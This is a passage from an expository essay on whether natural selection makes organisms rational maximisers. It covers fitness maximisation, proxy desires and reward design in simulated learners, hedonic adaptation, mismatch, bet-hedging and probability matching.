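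This ends the regress for those animals, but the threshold they inherit may still be wrong. An animal with a threshold of 0.75 loses less than 1% of the best net result, and selection may be too weak to remove so small an error. A change in the environment can do more damage. If no offer is now worth more than 0.75, an animal that accepts only offers of at least 0.8 will keep looking until it dies.

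Learning can correct this, since an animal that lowers its standard after repeated failure will soon accept something. But it then needs a rule for how quickly to lower its standard. If the standard falls too fast, a short run of bad luck will make the animal settle for poor offers in a good year. If it falls too slowly, the animal will waste a bad year searching. The animal might learn the right speed from experience, but only by using another rule for learning. Eventually it must rely on a rule it inherited, which works only to the extent that its circumstances resemble those of its ancestors.

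The proposal therefore explains how an agent can act well without endless thought, which is all that the biological standard requires. It is less helpful to a person who wants to know how long she should think about her pension, because she can reflect on her inherited habits and has to decide whether to trust them. Even she may not need to reason about how long to reason. Thorstad cites research suggesting that people control their thinking largely through feelings that arise as they think, rather than through beliefs about their own deliberation. A feeling of doubt, for example, can prompt someone to think for longer and takes little effort, and selection and experience could both have tuned it. But it is not very reliable, since people who say that the ball costs ten cents often show signs of knowing that they might be wrong and give that answer anyway.

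## What, if anything, does natural selection make organisms maximise?

An animal that inherits a good rule for when to stop searching leaves more offspring than one that inherits a bad rule, so the good rule spreads. The same argument applies to any behaviour if individuals differ in it, offspring tend to behave like their parents, and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose one bird in a thousand has a new feeding rule that its young inherit and that gives it 5% more surviving young than the others. The ratio of birds with the new rule to birds with the old one then grows by 5% a generation. After about 140 generations the two rules are equally common, and after another 140 only one bird in a thousand still has the old rule.

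If mutation later produces an even better rule, that rule will spread in the same way, until most birds feed about as well as any available rule allows. An observer could then predict the birds' behaviour by asking what a bird would do if it wanted as many surviving young as possible, although no bird has to want that. Biologists reason this way even about plants, for example when they call spines a cactus's strategy against animals that would eat it.

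The biologist Alan Grafen wanted to know when it is legitimate to treat organisms as maximising agents. *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) set out to connect population genetics with optimisation theory. Population genetics tracks how common each gene variant is from one generation to the next, while optimisation theory works out which feasible strategy an individual should choose, given a goal. If the two agree, a biologist can calculate the best feeding strategy and ignore the genetics, as behavioural ecologists usually do. Grafen later extended the argument to inclusive fitness, but he had to exclude cases in which the fitness of a behaviour depends on how common it is.

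Paternotte (2020) separates two easily confused questions: whether selection tends to maximise something, and whether it produces individuals who act as if they maximised something. The philosopher Samir Okasha makes a similar distinction in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in treating an organism as an agent with a goal, but tend to go wrong when they treat the process of selection as an agent.

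Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent is unity of purpose, which means that its traits evolved because they contribute to one goal, the organism's fitness. Some flowering plants fail this test because they carry mitochondrial genes that stop them producing pollen. A plant usually passes on its mitochondria through its seeds and not its pollen, so these genes can spread by making the plant put more into seeds, even if it loses more offspring through pollen than it gains through seeds. The sterility evolved because it helps these genes spread, so it would be a mistake to look for its benefit to the plant.

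Wilson objects that nearly every organism has some conflict of this kind among its genes. If an agent must have complete unity, hardly any organism is an agent, and if partial unity is enough, the condition doesn't tell a biologist when to stop treating the plant as an agent. He concludes that unity comes in degrees. That weakens Okasha's test for whole organisms, but a biologist can still apply it trait by trait. A plant with sterile flowers, for example, may still grow its roots in the way that serves its fitness. Okasha himself finds no theoretical guarantee that selection maximises fitness, and thinks biologists need evidence to justify assuming that it does.

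### Deriving the axioms of choice

Where the analogy does hold, it implies some of what economists call rationality. An animal that always picks the option with the most expected offspring has transitive preferences, because it ranks options by a number. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, derive the rest of expected utility theory by a similar argument. They assume a large asexual population in which one individual's luck is independent of another's. Luck then averages out within each type, so the type whose members have the most offspring on average takes over.

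Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal with no food has 0.2 offspring on average, one with a single unit of food has 1.2, and one with two units has 1.8. A type that always takes one unit multiplies by 1.2 each generation. A type that gambles on an even chance of two units or none multiplies by 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.0. After 20 generations the cautious type has grown 38-fold, while the gambling type has stayed the same size. To an economist, the cautious animals look like risk-averse maximisers of expected utility, whose utility function is the relation between food and expected offspring.

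This also explains why selection would favour the disputed independence condition. In Allais's puzzle, many people change their choice when the same 66 tickets lose their prize in both options. If the prizes were food, those tickets would add the same expected number of offspring to each option, so removing their prize could not change which option was better. A type with the Allais pattern would choose the worse option in one of the two cases, unless the options were equally good, and would decline relative to a type that chose consistently.

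William Cooper argued in 1987 that evolution leads to Savage's postulates, which extend expected utility to cases where an observer has to infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (Cooper 2009) presents a later version of the argument, a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies conform to the postulates. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread against it. The proof, in Cooper's *Appendix* (2009), assumes the conditions of one population model, Model 1. Cooper's *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* nevertheless proposes that evolutionary theory should replace the classical theory with something more general.

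These derivations depend on their assumptions about risk. If a drought hits every member of a type in the same year, bad luck no longer averages out, and the type with the most expected offspring may not take over. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the derivations also leave open whether anything in the brain corresponds to utility. Robson and Robalino think something does, and cite an experiment on two monkeys by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz. The experimenters estimated each monkey's utility curve from its choices between gambles over fruit juice and sure amounts. They then gave the monkey unexpected squirts of juice while recording from neurons that release dopamine. The firing rates rose with the amount of juice roughly as the utility curve did. The match suggests that utility can be a physical quantity in the brain, but it does not show that the firing causes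 the choice, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine mainly drives learning or wanting.

### When the fitter behaviour does not win

Even in a constant environment, a better rule may never spread. A new mutation that raises fitness by 1% dies out about 98% of the time, because its first few carriers can easily leave no young by chance. Biologists call such chance changes drift. Selection can also act only on variants that exist. A bird that could sense every worm under a lawn would outbreed its neighbours, but if no mutation produces such a bird, the best available forager is one that hops and listens.

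Genes do not spread independently of one another either. A gene that makes an animal a slightly worse forager can become common if it lies next to a disease-protecting gene on the chromosome, since offspring usually inherit both. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch describes a model by the statistician Patrick Moran in which two genes jointly affect fitness. Average fitness in Moran's population falls over time and settles at a level that is not a maximum of any kind. This happens because sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring.

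Sickle-cell anaemia is a simpler case. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection from malaria, and people with two copies have a severe disease. If those with one copy have a fitness of 1, those with none 0.9, and those with two 0.2, selection keeps the variant at one in nine of the population's copies of the gene. About 20% of people are then born with one copy, the fittest combination, while 79% have none and 1% have two. Selection cannot raise that 20%, because even when both parents have one copy, on average only half their children do.

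The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared such populations to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. For example, a later mutation might put both versions of the gene on one chromosome, so that every child could inherit the protection without the disease. If Hammerstein is right, genetic obstacles would matter less and less in the long run. But an animal alive today may belong to a population that these obstacles still hold back.

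Environments change too. An organism with a flexible rule can cope with some changes. For example, female red squirrels in North America bred 18 days earlier in response to a greater supply of spruce cones. But selection can only produce a flexible response to conditions that past generations met often enough and that gave some sign of their arrival.

Even without these obstacles, other members of the species can prevent average fitness from rising. Biologists illustrate this with the hawk–dove game, in which two animals of the same species compete for a prize, such as a nest site, that adds 2 units to the winner's fitness. Animals of the "hawk" type fight until one of them gets hurt, which lowers the loser's fitness by 4. Those of the "dove" type display but retreat if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so the average payoff is (2 − 4)/2 = −1.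 When two doves meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2, so the average payoff is 1.

| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction h of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, a hawk averages −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h and a dove averages 1 − h. These are equal when h is one half. Hawks do better when h is below one half, so they become more common, and doves do better when h is above it, so hawks become rarer. The population therefore settles at half hawks and half doves, with an average payoff of 0.5. A population of only doves would average 1, but a hawk born into it would get 2 at each meeting, and its descendants would multiply.

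The population's average payoff is 1 − 2h², so if the population begins with almost no hawks, selection lowers the average in every generation until it has halved. At that point hawks and doves both get 0.5, and no animal could do better by changing its behaviour. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which each individual's behaviour is a best response to what the others do. Birch points out that average fitness is rarely at its maximum in such an equilibrium, and can even be at its minimum, but that each organism still in a sense maximises its own fitness, given the behaviour of the others. A biologist who knows what the other animals are doing can therefore predict what one animal will do. Birch recommends giving up the search for a universal principle and instead showing, for particular traits, that the conditions for maximisation were met.

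### Why animals want food instead of descendants

Selection depends on descendants, but animals pursue food, sex and status, and most presumably have no concept of a descendant. Economists who study this often compare evolution to a firm's owner and the animal to a manager who knows more about daily operations. The owner can't give the manager detailed instructions, so she sets up rewards and lets him decide. The metaphor describes a division of labour between two sources of information. An animal can see where the fruit is this week, while its inherited tastes reflect how different foods affected thousands of generations of its ancestors, which it could never find out for itself.

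Robson and Robalino show why an animal would choose poorly if it relied on counting its own offspring. With option A, it has two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. With option B, the probabilities are reversed. An animal that tries each option once and then commits to whichever gave more, or picks at random after a tie, will choose B a third of the time. It will then average 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56. An animal born preferring A averages 5/3, or about 1.67, and after ten generations its type will have multiplied about twice as much as the type that experiments.

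Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, begin with an animal that understands the world perfectly and so needs only the desire for descendants. It would eat because it knew that eating helped it have them, and it would do better than an animal that also enjoyed food for its own sake. But such understanding is very hard to evolve. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and the change will spread if carrot-eaters have more young, however complicated the reason. A brain born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error to evolve. Nor can an individual learn everything it needs in one lifetime, since even after many years of plenty it would know little about the chance of famine next year.

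Their model animal can accept or reject an option, such as a risky meal. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It estimates both from unreliable signals, and has to interpret every signal by the same rule even if some are more reliable than others. Let δ be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. If surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1 and the act of eating has a utility of y, the animal eats whenever y + δ > 0. The best value of y is the one that satisfies

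E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

So when the animal is undecided, eating and not eating should actually be equally good on average. If its estimates are already right in those cases, the best y is zero and the animal needs no taste for food.

In one example, the animal sees p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of q is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a taste for food, the animal succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste, y = 1/3, makes it eat more often and raises its success rate to 52.5%. An animal that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste recovers a little under half of the success lost by not knowing q.

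The best taste corrects a mistake, so its strength does not measure how much an action contributes to fitness. An animal that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, needs no separate liking for courtship. The strength of the best taste also depends on the animal's mistake in close decisions, not its average mistake. An animal that overrates food in general may still need a taste for it if it underrates food when it is nearly undecided. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can suppress for only a few seconds. They suggest that the urge is strong because people hardly ever have reliable information that they should not blink.

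People also make different mistakes in different situations. A hunter who decides that today's hunt is too dangerous is often right, because he can learn about the animals and the terrain. If he decides that he can safely leave a steak uneaten, he is more likely to be wrong, because famine is hard to foresee. With a strong taste for steak, he would go on dangerous hunts, and with a weak one, he could turn down a meal in front of him. A moderate taste combined with discomfort at the sight of an uneaten steak works better, because he feels the discomfort only when the steak is there.

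The paper uses this to explain why people put the cashews away before dinner. They would most like to have no cashews in sight, but if the cashews are there, they would rather eat them than look at them and abstain. Someone with an ordinary utility function would never remove an option, because she could ignore it. If the model is right, selection can favour preferences that depart from the economists' picture of choice because they make the chooser fitter. But the paper shows only that such a preference would be useful, and does not test whether it evolved for this reason.

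### Rewarding a learner for the wrong thing

The usefulness of proxies is easier to measure in a computer simulation, where a researcher can define fitness and choose what the agents desire. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated agents that learn by trial and error to maximise reward, a number they receive at each step. Fitness was the amount of food an agent ate in its lifetime. The researchers tried many ways of assigning reward and looked for the one that led to the highest fitness.

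In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only from the same square. It learned a model of its world from experience and used it to plan, but the model represented the bird's situation only by what it could observe at the moment, so it left out which corridors the bird had just searched.

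The researchers rewarded the bird both for eating and for taking actions it had not taken recently in the same place. The second reward was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. They varied the weights on the two rewards and averaged the results over 200 simulated worlds.

| What the bird was rewarded for | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
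|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Birds rewarded only for eating did far worse than birds that wandered at random. After finding a worm, such a bird expected food in places where it had found some before, and got stuck. The best birds had the same faulty model, but they also liked novelty, which kept them moving from corridor to corridor. They still needed some reward for eating, or they would have ignored the worms they found.

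In the other experiment, an agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. The researchers tested about 54,000 reward schemes, and the best ones made opening a box more rewarding than other things a hungry agent could do. In one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, and agents with the best scheme spent that time playing with the boxes. When food arrived, they had already learned to reach and open them. They also moved back and forth between the two boxes, whereas agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed again.

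The best scheme could not have done worse than a reward for eating, because rewards for eating were among the candidates, so the informative results are the size of the gap and what the winning rewards consisted of. The gap depends on the agents' limitations, as one would expect from Samuelson and Swinkels' argument. According to Singh and colleagues, an agent with enough time, a stable world and a suitable way of representing it could learn to maximise its fitness from a simple reward for eating. The simulations were very small, and the researchers found the rewards by a systematic search, which is easier than waiting for mutations. A proxy can also be too strong. Some schemes led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time than the best scheme did, but those agents did not stop to eat.

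### Why satisfaction fades

A meal that delights someone after a bad week is merely adequate after a good one, which a taste for food does not explain. Robson and Robalino attribute this to the limited precision of the brain. Suppose an animal can only sort options into ten grades, and guesses when two options fall into the same grade. It makes the fewest mistakes if each grade covers a tenth of the options it actually meets, and it then picks the worse of two options 5% of the time. If conditions improve so much that most options fall into the top few grades, it can no longer tell many of them apart unless the grades move up too.

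In the simulation, the options improved permanently after 20,000 of 100,000 rounds, and each grade narrowed whenever an option fell into it. If satisfaction is measured as the number of grade boundaries an option exceeds, it averaged 4.5 out of 9 before the change and about 7.8 just after it. Mistakes rose to about 14% at the same time. As the grades adjusted, mistakes returned to 5% and satisfaction to 4.5, even though the animal was still getting better options than before the change.

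Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, reach a similar result by modelling happiness as a measuring instrument. They assume that happiness has a fixed maximum and minimum, and that a person cannot tell two actions apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Good actions then stand out best when the whole range of happiness is concentrated around the result expected from the best action. In the simplest version of the model, a gatherer is completely happy if she collects more fruit than this expected amount and completely unhappy if she collects less. This all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that extreme feelings place no burden on the body. If they did, happiness would rise smoothly, but still most steeply around the expected amount.

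The reference point has to change with whatever predicts success. If a gatherer's luck tends to persist from day to day, yesterday's harvest is the best guide to today's. Other people's harvests help to separate her own performance from conditions that affect everyone. In one version of the model, her reference point is her own last harvest plus the change in her peers' average harvest. If she gathered 10 kg yesterday while the others averaged 8, and they average 11 today, her reference point is 10 + 11 − 8 = 13 kg. If she gathers 12 kg today, she will be disappointed, although that is more than she gathered yesterday and more than the others average today. If the others average 11 kg again tomorrow, their harvests will not raise her reference point, which will be the 12 kg she gathered today.

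This gives a reason to care about relative position even when it brings no advantage of its own. It also makes reported happiness a poor measure of how well someone is doing, by either the biological or the economic standard. More fruit never makes the gatherer less happy on the same day, so she still ranks harvests consistently, but how much she would risk to get past the reference point changes from day to day. Explaining habituation and comparison with others is not a strong test of the model, because both were already well known. Another weakness is that Rayo and Becker assume that features which evolved among hunter-gatherers are still present.

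People often fail to anticipate that they will adapt. In a study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, students in Michigan and in Los Angeles reported similar satisfaction with their lives, but those in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be much more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman regarded this as an illusion that could lead to bad decisions. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that the illusion may instead be useful, because someone who foresaw that the satisfaction would fade might have too little reason to work now for a later benefit. By the psychological standard, someone who fails to foresee this still has a false belief about her own future.

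### Mismatch

A proxy works only while it correlates with fitness. That correlation can fail when there is a mismatch, which is a difference between the environment in which a behaviour was selected and the one in which it is now observed. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described a clear case in 1983. Males of a large Australian jewel beetle fly in search of females, which are brown and glossy with a dimpled surface. In Western Australia, Gwynne and Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were also brown and glossy and had rows of small glass bumps that reflected light in a similar way. When they put four bottles on the ground, two attracted beetles within half an hour. The males stayed until someone removed them, and ants attacked one while he was on a bottle.

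When the only large, brown, dimpled objects in the area were female beetles, a male that pursued such objects would have had more offspring than one that hesitated. The bottles changed the result of this behaviour but not the desire behind it. The beetle's choices may even be perfectly consistent, if he always prefers the larger and shinier object. Whether he is rational by the biological standard depends on whether the stated circumstances include the bottles.

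Explaining a self-defeating behaviour as a mismatch requires evidence that the behaviour used to serve fitness and that it stopped doing so because the environment changed. For the beetles, the bottles are an obvious change. Overeating where food is always plentiful is a plausible human example. Struggling to resist a bowl of cashews is a less clear one, because on Samuelson and Swinkels' account the same struggle would have been useful to a hunter looking at a steak.

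## Why would selection favour caution or random choice?

The type with the most expected offspring takes over only if luck averages out among its members. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) compares a safe type, whose members always have 5 offspring, with a risky type, whose members have 9 or 1 with equal probability. If the danger is a predator that finds some animals and misses others, about half of the risky animals have 9 offspring each year and the rest have 1. They average about 5, so neither type grows faster than the other.

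If the danger is the weather, all the risky animals have 9 offspring in a good year and all have 1 in a bad year. After five good years and five bad ones, the risky type has multiplied by 9⁵ = 59,049 and the safe type by 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million. Economists call separate risks like the predator "idiosyncratic" and shared risks like the weather "aggregate". Most real dangers combine the two.

Even with shared risk, the two types have the same expected size after ten years. The risky type falls far behind in most histories, and its average depends heavily on a few very lucky ones. Ten good years in a row have a probability of only 1 in 1,024 but account for about a third of that average.

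### The long-run growth rate

A type's size after many generations is its starting size multiplied by each generation's average number of offspring in turn. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If each generation's environment is an independent draw, the average of the logarithms settles down, by the law of large numbers, to

g = Σ p(s) log r(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the environment is in state s, and r(s) is the average number of offspring that members of the type have in that state. This is the long-run growth rate. In a large population, the type with the highest g eventually makes up almost everyone.

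Separate risk averages out within r(s), before the logarithm is taken, so it has no effect on g. Shared risk makes r(s) vary, which lowers g because a loss reduces a logarithm by more than an equal gain raises it. For example, a type that multiplies by 1.1 in good years and 0.9 in bad ones shrinks by 1% over one good year and one bad year, although its average multiplier is 1. Converting g back from logarithms gives the geometric mean, which for Okasha's risky type is √(9 × 1) = 3 offspring per generation.

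If all risk is shared, an animal that has to pick one gamble does best for its type by maximising the expected logarithm of its number of offspring. Economists would call this logarithmic utility. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that populations with this preference displace all others. Okasha points out that the result does not hold once some of the risk is separate.

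The same mathematics appears in gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even odds. Suppose that the tips are right with probability q = 0.75. If he stakes everything each time, his expected wealth grows by half with every bet, but the first wrong tip ruins him. If he stakes a fraction ℓ of his money, his long-run growth rate is

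q log(1 + ℓ) + (1 − q) log(1 − ℓ),

which is highest when ℓ = 2q − 1. He should therefore stake half of his money each time, and it will grow by about 14% per bet in the long run.

Kelly stressed that this rule follows from reinvesting the winnings, which makes successive bets multiply, and not from how the gambler values money. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return every week. Reproduction resembles reinvestment, because each generation's offspring are the next generation's parents.

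### Valley or plateau?

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) applies this reasoning to birds that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. All the birds have the same weather, which is sunny with probability 0.75 and otherwise rainy. A valley nest produces 3 young in sun and none in rain, when the valley floods. A plateau nest produces 3 young in rain and none in sun, when it is too hot and dry. The birds know nothing about the weather, and each inherits only a probability f of choosing the valley. Birds with the same f therefore multiply by 3f in sun and by 3(1 − f) in rain.

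| Probability of choosing the valley | Expected young per bird | Long-run multiplication per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.875 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 (extinct at the first rain) |

Birds that always choose the valley have the most young on average, but birds that choose it 75% of the time take over. Brennan and Lo simulated the competition, starting with ten birds of each type. After 13 generations there were 15.9 million valley-only birds and 31,149 of the 75% type. Rain then killed all the valley-only birds' young. By generation 25 the 75% type had grown to 174 million and the 90% type to 7.2 million.

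The simulation exaggerates that last gap. The population figures imply that each type had its own sequence of weather, and that the 75% type had only two or three rainy generations instead of the usual six or so. If both types had the same weather, the 75% type would typically be about ten times as numerous as the 90% type by then.

Choosing each option as often as it is the right one is called probability matching. It is exactly optimal here because the wrong site kills the whole brood, so the number of young produced at the right site doesn't affect the best proportion of nests. Similarly, if Kelly's gambler has to bet all his money across the possible outcomes, he should ignore the odds and bet in proportion to the probabilities. Tal and Tran (2020) note in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* that this rule no longer applies directly when the wrong choice is not lethal. If a nest at the wrong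 site still produced 0.5 young on average, the best proportion of valley nests would be 85%. If it produced 1, every bird should nest in the valley.

The result also depends on all nests sharing the same weather. If each nest had its own weather, a quarter of the valley nests would flood every year and the rest would produce 3 young each. The valley-only type would multiply by 2.25 in every generation and outgrow the others.

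Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it lowers the average number of offspring but raises the long-run growth rate. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes diversifying bet-hedging, like the birds' random choice, from conservative bet-hedging, which amounts to caution. For example, suppose there were also a hillside where a nest produced 1.8 young in any weather. A type that always nested there would have fewer expected young than the valley-only type, but in the long run it would grow faster than every mixture of valley and plateau.

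Seed dormancy is the best-studied example in plants, according to *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*. Some of a plant's seeds stay in the soil even when conditions are right for germination, so a drought that kills all the seedlings does not end the plant's line. Bacteria may do something similar when a few cells switch at random to a form that does not grow but survives antibiotics. Tal and Tran warn that clear cases in the wild are hard to identify, because varied behaviour can also come from genetic differences between individuals. The theory is also less reliable for small populations. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that the long-run growth rate does not determine which type survives in these populations, because a few bad years can wipe out a type before its advantage takes effect.

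### Is the plateau bird irrational?

Brennan and Lo write that such behaviour may be "irrational from the individual's perspective, but not from the population's perspective", and call it a primitive version of altruism. An example from Robson's *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), retold by Okasha, seems to support them. With option A, a single coin toss decides whether everyone has 9 offspring or everyone has 1. With option B, each individual tosses its own coin and has 8.5 or 1. An individual that cares only about its own number of offspring should choose A, which offers 9 rather than 8.5 at the same odds. But in the long run, a type that chooses A multiplies by only 3 per generation, while a type that chooses B multiplies by 4.75.

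Robson proved more generally that when the environment varies, selection favours a type that is less averse to separate risk, where each individual tosses its own coin, than to shared risk, where one toss decides for everyone. Such an animal values an even chance of 9 or 1 offspring more when the risk is separate. No utility function defined on its own number of offspring can represent this preference, because its own odds are the same in both cases, so the animal looks inconsistent by the economic standard.

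That depends on how one counts offspring. Selection depends on a type's share of the next generation, and 3 young are a larger share when other birds have done badly. In a population where 75% of the birds nest in the valley, the average bird has 2.25 young in a sunny year and 0.75 in a rainy one. A valley nest therefore does 3/2.25 = 1.33 times as well as the average with probability 0.75, and a plateau nest does 3/0.75 = 4 times as well with probability 0.25. Both have an expected relative success of exactly 1, so a bird does not lower its expected relative success by nesting on the plateau. If more than 75% of the birds chose the valley, a plateau nest would do better. Okasha, drawing on work by Grafen and others, shows that in general the winning type maximises expected relative fitness, and that an animal whose utility was its relative number of offspring would satisfy the economists'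 conditions.

Selection in Brennan and Lo's model acts on competing types, not on populations, so "good for the population" is also inaccurate. A type is a way of choosing that parents pass on to their young. Imagine a population in which 75% of the birds are born valley-nesters, 25% are born plateau-nesters, and the young always nest where their parents did. In its first year it produces as many young as a population of randomisers. But the first rain eliminates every valley-nester, and the next sunny year eliminates the rest. Randomising succeeds because each parent's descendants include both valley-nesters and plateau-nesters, and no bird has to sacrifice anything for unrelated neighbours. Randomising is rational by the biological standard, provided that the stated circumstances include both kinds of weather and fitness is relative, as its definition requires.

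An animal could hardly calculate its relative success, since it would have to know how the whole population was doing. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, suggest a way to hedge that requires neither this knowledge nor random choice. Suppose each animal can have 1 offspring for certain or join a shared gamble, in which all the gamblers have 4 offspring each or all have 0.25, with equal odds. If all the animals choose the same option, the population does not grow in the long run. If only the bolder half gambles in each generation, the population grows in the long run by a factor of 1.25 per generation.

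Each animal in this model has a stable attitude to risk and picks the option it prefers, so choices vary because animals differ. In the best arrangement, the boldest animals care only about the average number of offspring, while the most cautious would exchange this gamble for a certain 0.47 offspring. Parents of every kind must have both bold and cautious young, or the bold and the cautious would become separate types and the hedge would be lost. Heller and Nehama also assume that there is only one risky option at a time.

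### What limits intelligence

A bird that could predict the weather would not need to hedge. Brennan and Lo define intelligence broadly, as any link between an individual's choices and their results that raises its reproductive success. If this ability required no energy, selection would keep improving it until every choice was right. But attention, memory and planning use energy that could go into offspring, so improvement stops when the energy needed for more accuracy would reduce reproduction more than the better choices would increase it.

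Suppose that in one type of nesting bird, 80% choose the right site whatever the weather. The type averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 young per bird, or 2.2 if the necessary brain reduces the average by 0.2. This is well above the 1.71 of the best birds that know nothing. In another type, 90% choose correctly, which raises the average to 2.7, but the larger brain lowers it by 0.6, to 2.1. Selection therefore favours the less accurate type, and its members keep making mistakes that a better brain would avoid.

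The result, which Brennan and Lo call satisficing, is closer to bounded optimality because selection produces the best balance between accuracy and its drawbacks, not just an acceptable one. They also expect several levels of intelligence to coexist where the drawbacks depend on the environment. The model gives little information about how large the drawbacks are for any real animal, so it explains why there should be a limit but not where it is.

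### Why do people match probabilities?

In a common experiment, people repeatedly guess whether a light will flash on the left or the right. If each flash has a two-thirds chance of being on the left, someone who always guesses left is right 67% of the time. Many people instead guess left on about two-thirds of the trials, so they are right only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time. Brennan and Lo suggest that this habit has the same origin as the birds' random nesting.

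In the experiment, unlike in the nesting problem, a wrong guess is not fatal, and a participant's winnings over hundreds of trials add up instead of multiplying, like those of the gambler who may bet only a dollar a week. Bet-hedging can therefore explain matching only as a habit that improved fitness under shared risk and persists where it does not. Brennan and Lo cite matching in ants, bees, fish and pigeons as a sign of an ancient origin. But *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) reports that rats, monkeys, pigeons and fish tend to settle on the better option.

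Feher da Silva and Baldo attribute matching to the ability to learn patterns. They simulated animals with small neural networks. An animal's fitness was the number of digits it predicted correctly in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each sequence repeated a string of between 3 and 729 digits, two-thirds of them 1s. After 1,000 generations, the larger networks could predict the short strings almost perfectly. Networks that could not learn their string, because it was too long or they were too small, predicted 1 every time.

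The researchers then shuffled the digits, which removed the pattern. The animals that had learned a pattern still predicted 1 about two-thirds of the time and were right in about 56% of cases. Those that had failed to learn one still predicted 1 every time and were right in about 67%. The more capable animals did worse because they kept predicting 1 as often as it had appeared in the sequence, even though they could no longer tell when it would appear.

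With these frequencies, learning patterns is still better on average if more than a quarter of sequences have a pattern that the animal can learn, because it gains 33 percentage points when there is a pattern and loses 11 when there is none. But each simulated animal evolved to reproduce one particular string and could not look for new ones, so the simulation is only a rough model of a person searching for a rule.

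Evidence from people gives the idea partial support. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* notes that people who match when there is no pattern are more accurate when there is one, as expected if they are searching for patterns. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, 84 young adults chose between two options, one of which was right 70% of the time. The analysis estimated that 85% of them searched for patterns, but that this reduced their performance by only 6%. Trying the other option to see what would happen reduced it by 19%, and giving too much weight to recent results reduced it by 13%.

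Both habits make sense for someone who suspects that the odds may change. Uncertainty about how the sequence arises therefore explains human matching better than inherited bet-hedging does, and it requires no shared risk. If uncertainty is the cause, someone who is convinced that the sequence is random and the odds are fixed should stop searching, whereas an inherited tendency to randomise could persist.

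### When risk-seeking wins

Selection can also favour gambling. Gambling on food raises the expected number of offspring when each extra unit of food adds more to fitness than the last, a case considered by Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*. Selection can also favour gambles when offspring inherit the results of their parents' gambles, as *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) shows. Suppose half of a type's founders settle on good land and have 3 young each, the others settle on poor land and have 1 each, and the young stay where they were born. The descendants of the founders on good land soon make up nearly the whole type, which then multiplies by almost 3 per generation instead of the original average of 2.

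Neither mechanism explains the most recent result, from *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, November 2026). Wu and Pulcu simulated agents choosing between pairs of gambles, such as a 40% chance of 85 points and an 80% chance of 35. The agents differed in how they valued points, how they perceived probabilities and how randomly they chose. When there were 15 types of agent, those that judged gambles by their true expected value took over, unless choices were very random. When there were 1,000 randomly generated types in each of 10,000 environments, the winners were mostly risk-seeking, meaning they valued 80 points more than twice as much as 40.

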